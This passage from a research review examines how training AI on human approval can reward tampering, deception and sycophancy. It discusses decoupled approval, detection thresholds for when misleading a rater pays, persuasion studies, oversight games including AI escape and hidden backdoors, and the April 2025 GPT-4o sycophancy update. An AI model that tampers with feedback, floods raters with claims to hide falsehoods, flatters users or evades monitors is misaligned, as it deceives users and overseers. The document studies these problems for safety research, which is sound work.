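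Shah is right that the outcome depends on how well the grader spots tricks, but the rater in the loan question can't tell a false citation from a real one. Turner's point about history applies most directly to existing methods. An assistant trained against a reward model repeatedly practices whatever raises its score, and that practice could teach it a great deal about the reward model's weaknesses.

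### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Tampering is easier to handle than deception, and researchers at DeepMind found a partial solution that needs no model of the rater inside the agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from an impractical scheme in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor and gets a score before acting. The action can't affect its own score, because the score comes first. Their method achieves something similar without making the agent wait. At each step:

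1. The agent's policy picks an action to take.
2. The same policy separately picks a second action, the query, by an independent draw.
3. The agent takes the action, and the supervisor scores the query.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to that score, and learns nothing about the action taken.

Suppose the bank's assistant can either answer properly, which deserves an 8, or exploit a fault in the rating form, which deserves a 2 but adds 10 to whatever score the form records next. Under ordinary training with approval, answering earns 8 and tampering earns 2 + 10 = 12, so training favors tampering. Now suppose the assistant picks each option half the time and training uses decoupled approval:

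| Action taken | Score if the query is "answer" | Score if the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 8 | 2 |
| Tamper | 18 | 12 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

Tampering raises both averages by 5, so answering keeps its correct 6-point lead. The general proof uses the same reasoning. The recorded score is δ + c, where δ is the supervisor's true approval of the query and c is the distortion caused by the action taken. The query and the action are drawn independently, so c is the same on average for every query. Adding the same amount to every option's score doesn't change which options the training update favors, so c drops out of the expected update.

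Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. They stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push, and counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
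| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures come from one type of learning algorithm. With another, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Myopia prevented much of the tampering, because the myopic agents didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks, though they moved them when they met them on the way to an apple. Decoupling prevented most of the remaining tampering. Penalizing tampering was far less effective. An agent trained alongside a tampering detector learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

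The experiment didn't test whether an agent could fool its supervisor, because the supervisor was a program that already knew the value of each action. The proof covers only distortions that affect every query equally. If a charming reply puts a customer in a good mood and they score everything higher, decoupling cancels the effect. Decoupling fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only for queries about themselves. A reply that convinces the rater that citations show an answer is good would raise the scores of other replies with citations.

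Decoupling also doesn't correct an error in the supervisor's opinion of the query. If the customer is asked to rate the reply with the invented source, without being sent it as an answer, she still gives it a 9 and the candid reply a 7. Her error is part of δ, which the method preserves. Separating the query from the action also makes less difference for an assistant that acts by writing than for a robot. A supervisor can judge the action of pushing a block without the robot doing it, but a rater has to read a reply to judge it, and reading it is how the reply would influence her.

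### Ratings that have to predict the future

All these designs need someone who can tell whether an action is good before seeing how it turns out. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that this requirement removes much of the case for myopic training. An agent that ignores later scores learns nothing useful about long tasks unless the current score already reflects later consequences, so the supervisor has to predict them. The developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, could train it just by rewarding wins. Ngo thinks that having to explain the merit of each move in advance would have delayed the project by years or decades.

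MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, as Filan spells out, later adopted ratings of this forward-looking kind. Ngo's objection is that they can teach an agent to plan just as later rewards would. He shows that any myopic score M can be turned into a reward for a far-sighted agent that favors the same actions:

R = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows and a′ any action available there. Suppose an action scores 9, the best action at the next step scores 8, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. A far-sighted agent adds back the 7.2 it expects from the next step and arrives at 9, the same figure the myopic agent uses, so if planning helps one of them to score well, it also helps the other.

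*Non-myopia stories* gives a practical version of this argument. An AI system adds one feature to a company's software in each episode, and a programmer rates the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The system might learn to simulate the release, count the users and choose the feature that attracts the most. It would then be pursuing long-term growth, even though each episode ends with a single rating.

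Ngo acknowledges that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence how developers train it. An agent that can manipulate its rater breaks that condition, so he gives a separate argument about manipulation. In his example, a model writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph. The model plans a book that contains propaganda in favor of AI. To judge whether the first paragraph is a good start, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book and is swayed by the propaganda in her own prediction. She then gives the first paragraph a higher rating, which reinforces the model's habit of planning to influence her.

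A supervisor could avoid this by predicting less, but Ngo thinks she would then be unable to train a capable agent. To reward a system for making the right bolt for a rocket, she has to foresee in detail how the bolt will be used. He expects engineering to need more precise predictions than persuasion does, so a supervisor with enough foresight to train a rocket builder would also have enough to be persuaded.

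The weak point in Ngo's argument is the assumption that an evaluator has to reconstruct the persuasive material to predict its effects. An engineer can judge a bolt from drawings and load calculations, which contain no persuasive material. The argument is much stronger when the work is itself persuasion, such as a speech or an advertisement.

Shah accepted that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking, but he still defended approval, arguing that small mistakes in a reward for outcomes can make disastrous behavior optimal, whereas small mistakes in approval rarely do. In one case, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling. Turner, who was then more favorable to approval, added that an agent trained on approval would seek power only if many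 separate judgments happened to fit together into a dangerous plan.

Much of the dispute is about how people judge actions. Ngo thinks a useful supervisor mostly estimates consequences, so her ratings share the faults of rewards for outcomes. Shah thinks people often rely on habits and rules. Most people reject killing one patient to save five with his organs, usually without forecasting the results. A supervisor can likewise mark down a source for being invented without forecasting anything, as long as she knows it is invented. Shah also assumes that the supervisor, with enough assistance, is more capable than the agent. He agrees that if she weren't, she would probably have to judge consequences instead.

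A supervisor would rate an agent's actions more accurately if she waited to see their results. Ngo calls this "semi-myopia", where she watches the whole sequence of actions and then rates each one. This helps her rate actions such as sending an email, whose value becomes clear only when the reply arrives. Ngo accepts that it also gives every earlier action a chance to influence her before she rates it.

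Evan Hubinger, another researcher in the debate, pointed to a kind of training that doesn't use ratings. The overseer writes her own best answer, and the model is scored on how closely its reply matches. A bank employee answering the loan question would say that it depends on the contract, so a reply with an invented source would score badly because it differs from hers. The model can't gain by impressing her, since she never judges its reply. Ngo called the point reasonable but doubted that such systems could compete with those trained in other ways. A model trained this way also copies the overseer's mistakes, and it can't learn to give better answers than she could write unless she has help.

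## How the capability gap raises the payoff from persuasion

Shah's defense of approval relied on a supervisor who, with enough help, is more capable than the agent. Christiano suggested that losing this advantage would make approval less useful rather than dangerous. His Arbital essay says the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions is limited by the lesser of the agent's ability and the overseer's, because the agent does only what looks good to both. In chess, for example, it would pass over a brilliant move if the overseer couldn't see its point. If the agent is smarter than the overseer expects, Christiano thinks the only problem is that some of its intelligence goes unused. In the extreme case, the agent knows exactly what the overseer will say about every action, so it does what the overseer would tell it to do.

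But an agent that can predict all of Hugh's verdicts can also predict his mistakes. An approval-maximizing agent won't leave its extra ability unused if it can spend it on making a bad answer look good. Suppose a bank customer can't recognize any quality in an honest answer beyond 7 out of 10:

| Assistant | Best honest answer | Best misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Worth 6, rated 6 | Worth 3, rated 5 |
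| Strong | Worth 9, rated 7 | Worth 3, rated 9 |

The weak assistant gives her an honest answer worth 6. By Christiano's rule, the strong one should do at least as well, since the lesser of 9 and 7 is 7. But its misleading answer gets a higher rating than its honest one, because her limited ability caps the credit only an honest answer can earn. She therefore receives an answer worth 3 and would have been better off with the weak assistant.

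Christiano's design has defenses that this assistant lacks, such as Hugh's long deliberation and his approval of each step in Arthur's reasoning. Christiano also expected Hugh to become more capable along with Arthur, for instance by having one approval-directed agent help him oversee a more powerful successor. The claim is plausible for an agent with all of these defenses, but training on ratings of finished answers provides none of them.

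### When misleading pays

Suppose misleading the evaluator gains g points over an honest answer if she doesn't notice and loses c points if she does. If she notices with probability p, the expected gain is

(1 − p)g − pc

This is positive when p is below g/(g + c), which is the detection threshold.

In the loan example, the customer gave the invented source a 9 and the candid answer a 7, so g is 2. Suppose she would give a 1 if she caught the fake, which makes c equal to 6. The threshold is then 2/8, or 0.25. If she catches half of all invented sources, the assistant loses an average of 2 points by inventing one (1 − 3). If she catches one in ten, it gains an average of 1.2 points (1.8 − 0.6). The assistant has the same motives in both cases, but the customer is less able to catch invented sources in the second.

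A wider capability gap can push the assistant past the threshold because a better liar is harder to catch, which lowers p, or more impressive, which raises g. Harsher penalties can offset this only within limits. For honesty to be the better choice, c would have to exceed 18 at p = 0.1 and 198 at p = 0.01. A customer who rates from 1 to 10 can take at most 6 points off an answer that would otherwise get a 7. Developers can impose larger penalties in later audits, but they also have to catch the lie.

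General suspicion doesn't deter the assistant either, because it also punishes honest answers. If the customer wrongly rejects honest answers with probability f, and each rejected one also loses c points, the assistant scores higher on average by misleading her when p is below (g + fc)/(g + c). With f at 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.325, so she has to catch a larger share of misleading answers to deter them. She has to be able to tell the two kinds of answer apart, because if she rejects both equally often, misleading her gives the higher average score at any rejection rate below 100%.

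### Improvements nobody can see

An assistant can also gradually come to favor sounding good over being accurate, even if it says nothing false. Suppose training could make its answers either 1 point more accurate or more assured in tone. The assured tone adds half a point to the rating and nothing to the true value. If the customer notices the extra accuracy 80% of the time, it adds 0.8 points to the average rating, so training favors accuracy. At 30%, it adds only 0.3 points, so training favors the assured tone.

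As an assistant becomes more capable than its evaluator, she can detect a smaller share of the improvements it could still make to its work. The improvements she can't detect don't raise her approval, but better presentation still does. Catching lies doesn't solve this problem, because the assistant can win approval by sounding confident without saying anything false.

### Knowledge, time and influence

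The capability gap combines gaps in knowledge, time to check, and skill at influencing people. The customer may not know the bank's terms, or may be able to look them up but have only two minutes. The assistant may also be better than she is at choosing reassuring words. A bank could close the knowledge gap by hiring a specialist to do the rating, and the time gap by giving raters longer. Neither would necessarily help with the skill gap, since a specialist with plenty of time can still be swayed by a reassuring tone.

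More knowledge helps an evaluator on only some tasks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one language model to flag another's errors and measured how its success correlated with the difference in ability between the two. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the correlation was weak (0.12), and the best results came from pairs of equally large models from different families. On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, more capable checkers did noticeably better (0.63). But these were ordinary mistakes, and an agent that gains by misleading its evaluator would favor errors the evaluator is likely to miss.

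### How persuasive current systems are

The best measurements of influence come from experiments on politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human or AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

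The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the random members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
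| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

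Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

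Suppose a conversation contains one invented claim and a rater has time to check four claims at random. If the conversation has 12 claims in total, she finds the invented one 33% of the time. This is above the 25% threshold in the loan example, so inventing the claim lowers the agent's expected approval. If the conversation has 37 claims, she finds the invented one 11% of the time, so inventing it raises the agent's expected approval. An agent can therefore make lying worthwhile by making more claims, without getting better at lying.

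Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods without checking. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about lasting influence on the public, but it does not reduce a myopic agent's payoff, because the agent is rated while the effect is strongest.

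### What persuasion does to accuracy

An earlier experiment is closer to approval training, because it selected replies for their predicted effect on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims using an AI system whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

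In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The system selected replies only for predicted persuasiveness, so the loss of accuracy was a side effect.

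Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use that strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Across all models and conditions, 81% of claims were accurate.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. This is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that lying brought no extra benefit in these conversations. But selection for approval might still not preserve accuracy, because if true and false claims persuade equally well, the agent wouldn't earn higher ratings by spending effort to check its claims.

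### Oversight as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chances of success change with the gap in general ability. Language models competed in four games, with one side trying to get past the overseer and the other trying to stop it. In Mafia, a hidden killer tries to avoid being voted out by five villagers. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a program and an inspector looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it.

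They expressed ability in Elo, the rating system used in chess. In an evenly balanced game, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

| Game | A more capable deceiver | A more capable overseer | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Wins more often | Wins more often, with a steeper gain | 13.5% |
| Debate | No clear change | Wins more often | 51.7% |
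| Backdoor Code | Wins much more often | Wins slightly more often | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Little change | Wins more often | 9.4% |

A debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's much higher figure is not directly comparable with the rest. The success rates are projections from fitted trends, and they assume that developers bridge the gap with the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, each checking a model somewhat stronger than itself.

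A chain of overseers helps only if the game favors the overseer when both sides are equally able. Suppose the game gives the overseer a 300-point Elo advantage, but the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability. A single overseer is then effectively 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points each, both overseers are effectively 100 points ahead and each succeeds 64% of the time, so the chain succeeds 41% of the time. With four steps, each overseer succeeds more often, but all four must succeed, and the chain's success rate drops to about 33%. If the game doesn't favor the overseer, adding steps lowers the success rate.

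In these results, more capable models were not always better at deception. In debate and Wargames, greater ability gave the deceiving side little or no advantage. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder for the inspector to spot than those of weaker models, so the higher win rate did not come from a lower p in the threshold.

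Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, so the games measure how well models can deceive when instructed, not what they would learn from training on approval. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) has since extended the question to negotiations between models of unequal capability.

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used weak models to teach stronger ones to prefer harmless answers, while a second objective, such as helpfulness, conflicted with that goal. They counted the new mistakes this conflict caused and classed a mistake as deceptive if the strong model was confident about that kind of case and the weak model was not. The share of deceptive mistakes grew as the capability gap between the models widened, and putting an intermediate model between them reduced that share somewhat.

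The trend fits the argument about p, since the stronger models tended to make mistakes where their teachers couldn't tell. But a stronger student is also confident about more cases, so part of the trend could arise because more of its mistakes would count as deceptive even if they were spread at random. The students also learned to match the weak model's judgments instead of seeking its approval, so the experiment doesn't show a model discovering that hidden mistakes earn approval.

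### Stronger persuaders, same audience

If the capability gap raises the payoff from misleading people, a stronger agent should mislead the same evaluator more often. Few experiments test this directly. The best one with a human audience is the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose models differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion, or 1.8 among models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way.

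For models that companies had fine-tuned in their own ways, the estimated gain was 0.3 points, and the data were consistent with no gain. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in scale. Choosing replies with the reward model raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. General ability therefore helps an agent persuade the same kind of audience, but what it has been trained to do can matter more. This makes training on approval a concern even before an agent is much more capable than its evaluators.

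In experiments where models try to persuade other models, a stronger persuader has helped even less. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception*, tested every pairing of four models as deceiver and evaluator. The deceivers wrote over 10,000 explanations arguing for the wrong verdict on exam answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20% after it read these explanations, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

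Weaker evaluators were more easily fooled, but stronger deceivers did worse, partly because GPT-3.5, the strongest, failed to argue for the wrong verdict in about 16% of a hand-checked sample. Removing such cases weakened that pattern but didn't reverse it. Even the weakest models' explanations worked well, which also left little room for a stronger deceiver to do better. All four models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

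*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among seven models that tried to persuade each other in pairs. Weaker models were easier to persuade, while the persuader's ability mattered less. On simple questions, a more powerful persuader was only slightly more effective. This suggests that the evaluator's weakness can matter more than the agent's strength, at least on questions like these. If so, replacing a weak evaluator would reduce manipulation more than limiting the agent's ability would.

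An evaluator that seems hard to persuade isn't necessarily a good one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used language models as judges in legal decisions and measured how much each judge's decision depended on which model argued the case. For some judges it hardly mattered, and further analysis suggested that at least some of these couldn't tell stronger arguments from weaker ones. Such a judge resists a skilled liar, but it also gives an honest agent no credit for a better argument.

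### From voters to raters

An agent should in some ways find it harder to persuade a rater about its own work than to persuade someone about politics or a donation. The rater can run a program or look up a source, whereas political questions often have no correct answer to check. The rater may also have instructions, training and a reason to distrust an agent that praises itself. But a rater could be easier to persuade in other ways, because people often hold political opinions they care about, while a rater may have no prior opinion of an answer and nothing to lose by accepting it. The available evidence doesn't settle which differences matter more.

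If the AI's effect of about 13 points out of 100 did carry over to ratings, it would equal a little over one mark on a ten-point scale. That would be enough to change the assistant's choice in the loan example, where one mark separates the candid answer from the overconfident one.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) is the closest test of persuading a grader about the work it is grading, though its graders were AI models. It added persuasive remarks to solutions of math problems and compared their scores with those of the same solutions without the remarks. All four models gave inflated scores in at least some cases. GPT-4o resisted best, but an appeal to return a favor still raised its scores on five of the six problem sets. Since the mathematics stayed the same, the remarks alone caused the increases. The experiment didn't vary how strong the persuader was, and human graders might find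 such an appeal ridiculous.

A more direct test would show the same human raters work from increasingly capable agents, with and without each agent's argument for its own work. Both conditions would need good and bad work to show whether the arguments raise all scores equally, which would mean the raters had become more generous, or mainly raise the scores of bad work, which would mean they had become worse at telling it from good work. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test AI judges on 96 wrong and 84 right answers that one model gave to questions about images.

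## Flattery and agreement within a single reply

An assistant can easily win approval in a single reply, without any planning, by telling people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement or praise comes at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant, "There's no fee for repaying my loan early, is there?", but her contract includes one. She rates the reply before she has any reason to check it. If she likes being right, agreeing with her gets a higher score than correcting her. Agreeing also leaves her with a false belief, so it counts as deception.

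### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a preference for agreement passes from raters to a trained model. Suppose raters comparing replies to the customer's question choose one that agrees with her over one that corrects her 55% of the time. To predict those choices, a standard reward model has to score the agreeing reply about 0.2 higher, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45).

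Developers then train the assistant on this score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a reply y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(β r(y))

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward score, and β sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty. A score gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2β). If the original model agreed with the customer 20% of the time, the trained model agrees 23% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 10 and 93% when β is 20. When β is large, the model agrees almost every time even though the raters were nearly evenly split, because training favors the higher-scoring reply however small the gap is.

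The effect is much weaker when the original model assigns a high probability to its answer. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, a β of 10 raises that to 0.7%.

Agreement can also win most comparisons without getting the higher average score. Suppose an agreeing reply beats each of nine corrections 55% of the time but loses to a tenth, unusually clear correction 90% of the time. The average log-odds of agreement winning are (9 × 0.2 − 2.2)/10, or −0.04, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average, and light training makes the assistant less sycophantic. Heavy training can make it more sycophantic if a few agreeing replies have exceptionally high scores, even when corrections score higher on average.

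The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, so Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then selected the highest-scoring reply from a set. Larger sets increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, where corrections scored higher.

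### What raters preferred in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from real preference data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used these features to predict which reply people had preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, which is close to a 55 to 45 split. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and being more truthful also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

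The same researchers tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, though they could name the right one when asked. All five are now obsolete, but the study was important because it connected this behavior to the ratings used in training.

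Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies to users who believed them. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so it argued persuasively for the error. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored it higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

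Optimizing against this reward model had mixed results. Picking the best of up to 32 replies made an assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or misattribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and misattributed poems became more common. In another test, researchers told a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies. Although the reward model favored honest replies overall, about 75% of the chosen replies to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies higher would have cut this to about 25%.

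### When users rate their own advice

The human raters in that experiment didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asks the question also rates the reply, because someone who holds a misconception will favor an answer that repeats it. Experiments on personal advice show that users do give higher ratings to replies that take their side.

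Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a person's actions or self-image and not just a factual claim. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang trash on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable" and expressed regret about the lack of bins. The top human reply said that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their trash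 home.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, they had an eight-turn conversation with an AI about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the estimated effects of sycophancy, in points on seven-point scales.

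| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Sycophantic advice made participants less willing to repair a relationship, but they rated it higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after the disapproving reply, compared with 50% after the sycophantic one.

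People rated the same advice lower when the researchers told them it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "honest". A rater who mistakes agreement for objectivity won't mark it down, so telling raters to reward honest replies may not help much.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from liking praise rather than disliking criticism. Either way, an agent that maximizes ratings scores higher by taking the user's side. A gain of half a point on a seven-point scale looks small, as does a 55 to 45 split among raters, but either can be enough to influence what such an agent learns.

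### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Using users' ratings in training can lead a model to flatter them, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

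In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that in the update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

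A small change in the weights of the reward signals can reverse what training favors. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while users' thumbs-up/down ratings score agreement 2 points above a correction. If the ratings make up 20% of the reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the correction leads by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4). At 40%, agreement leads by 0.2 (0.8 − 0.6).

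OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings will do well on these measures, so the A/B test missed the same problem as the training signal it was supposed to check.

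Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block releases over problems of this kind even when A/B tests look good.

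The episode is the best-known case of approval training producing sycophancy in a widely used product, but OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the cause. The company called the account an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs data. The company also said that memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

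### Agreement learned from text and from approval

A model's own approval training can't be the only source of its sycophancy, because some sycophancy appears before that training begins. Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it to imitate example replies, and only after that train it for approval, using preferences between replies.

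Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families at different training stages. They gave each one multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the line moved the model toward B and how large a lead the model's own answer had without it. A claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3, so a model can change its answers less often than another and still be just as easily influenced.

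Every base model deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. This is expected of models trained to predict text, because a passage that quotes an expert's answer usually goes on to treat it as correct. The deference also seems to develop early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one base model, OLMo 2, the effect of a suggested answer appeared within a few billion tokens of training.

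Giving in to an objection has a different origin, in the training that follows the base model. When a user questioned an answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it, while every version with further training dropped it more often. If the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would keep its firmly held answers more often.

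Further training includes imitation as well as approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by running three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The second measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third checks whether its advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions. The figures below are averages across the three models.

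| Test | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Spares the user in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the increase in sycophantic advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on opinions in the model OLMo 3, came from a stage of reinforcement learning after preference training.

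These base models abandoned correct answers at a high rate, which seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models hold firm, but the two tests differ. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the answer from the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, and graded free-form replies, which base models often garble.

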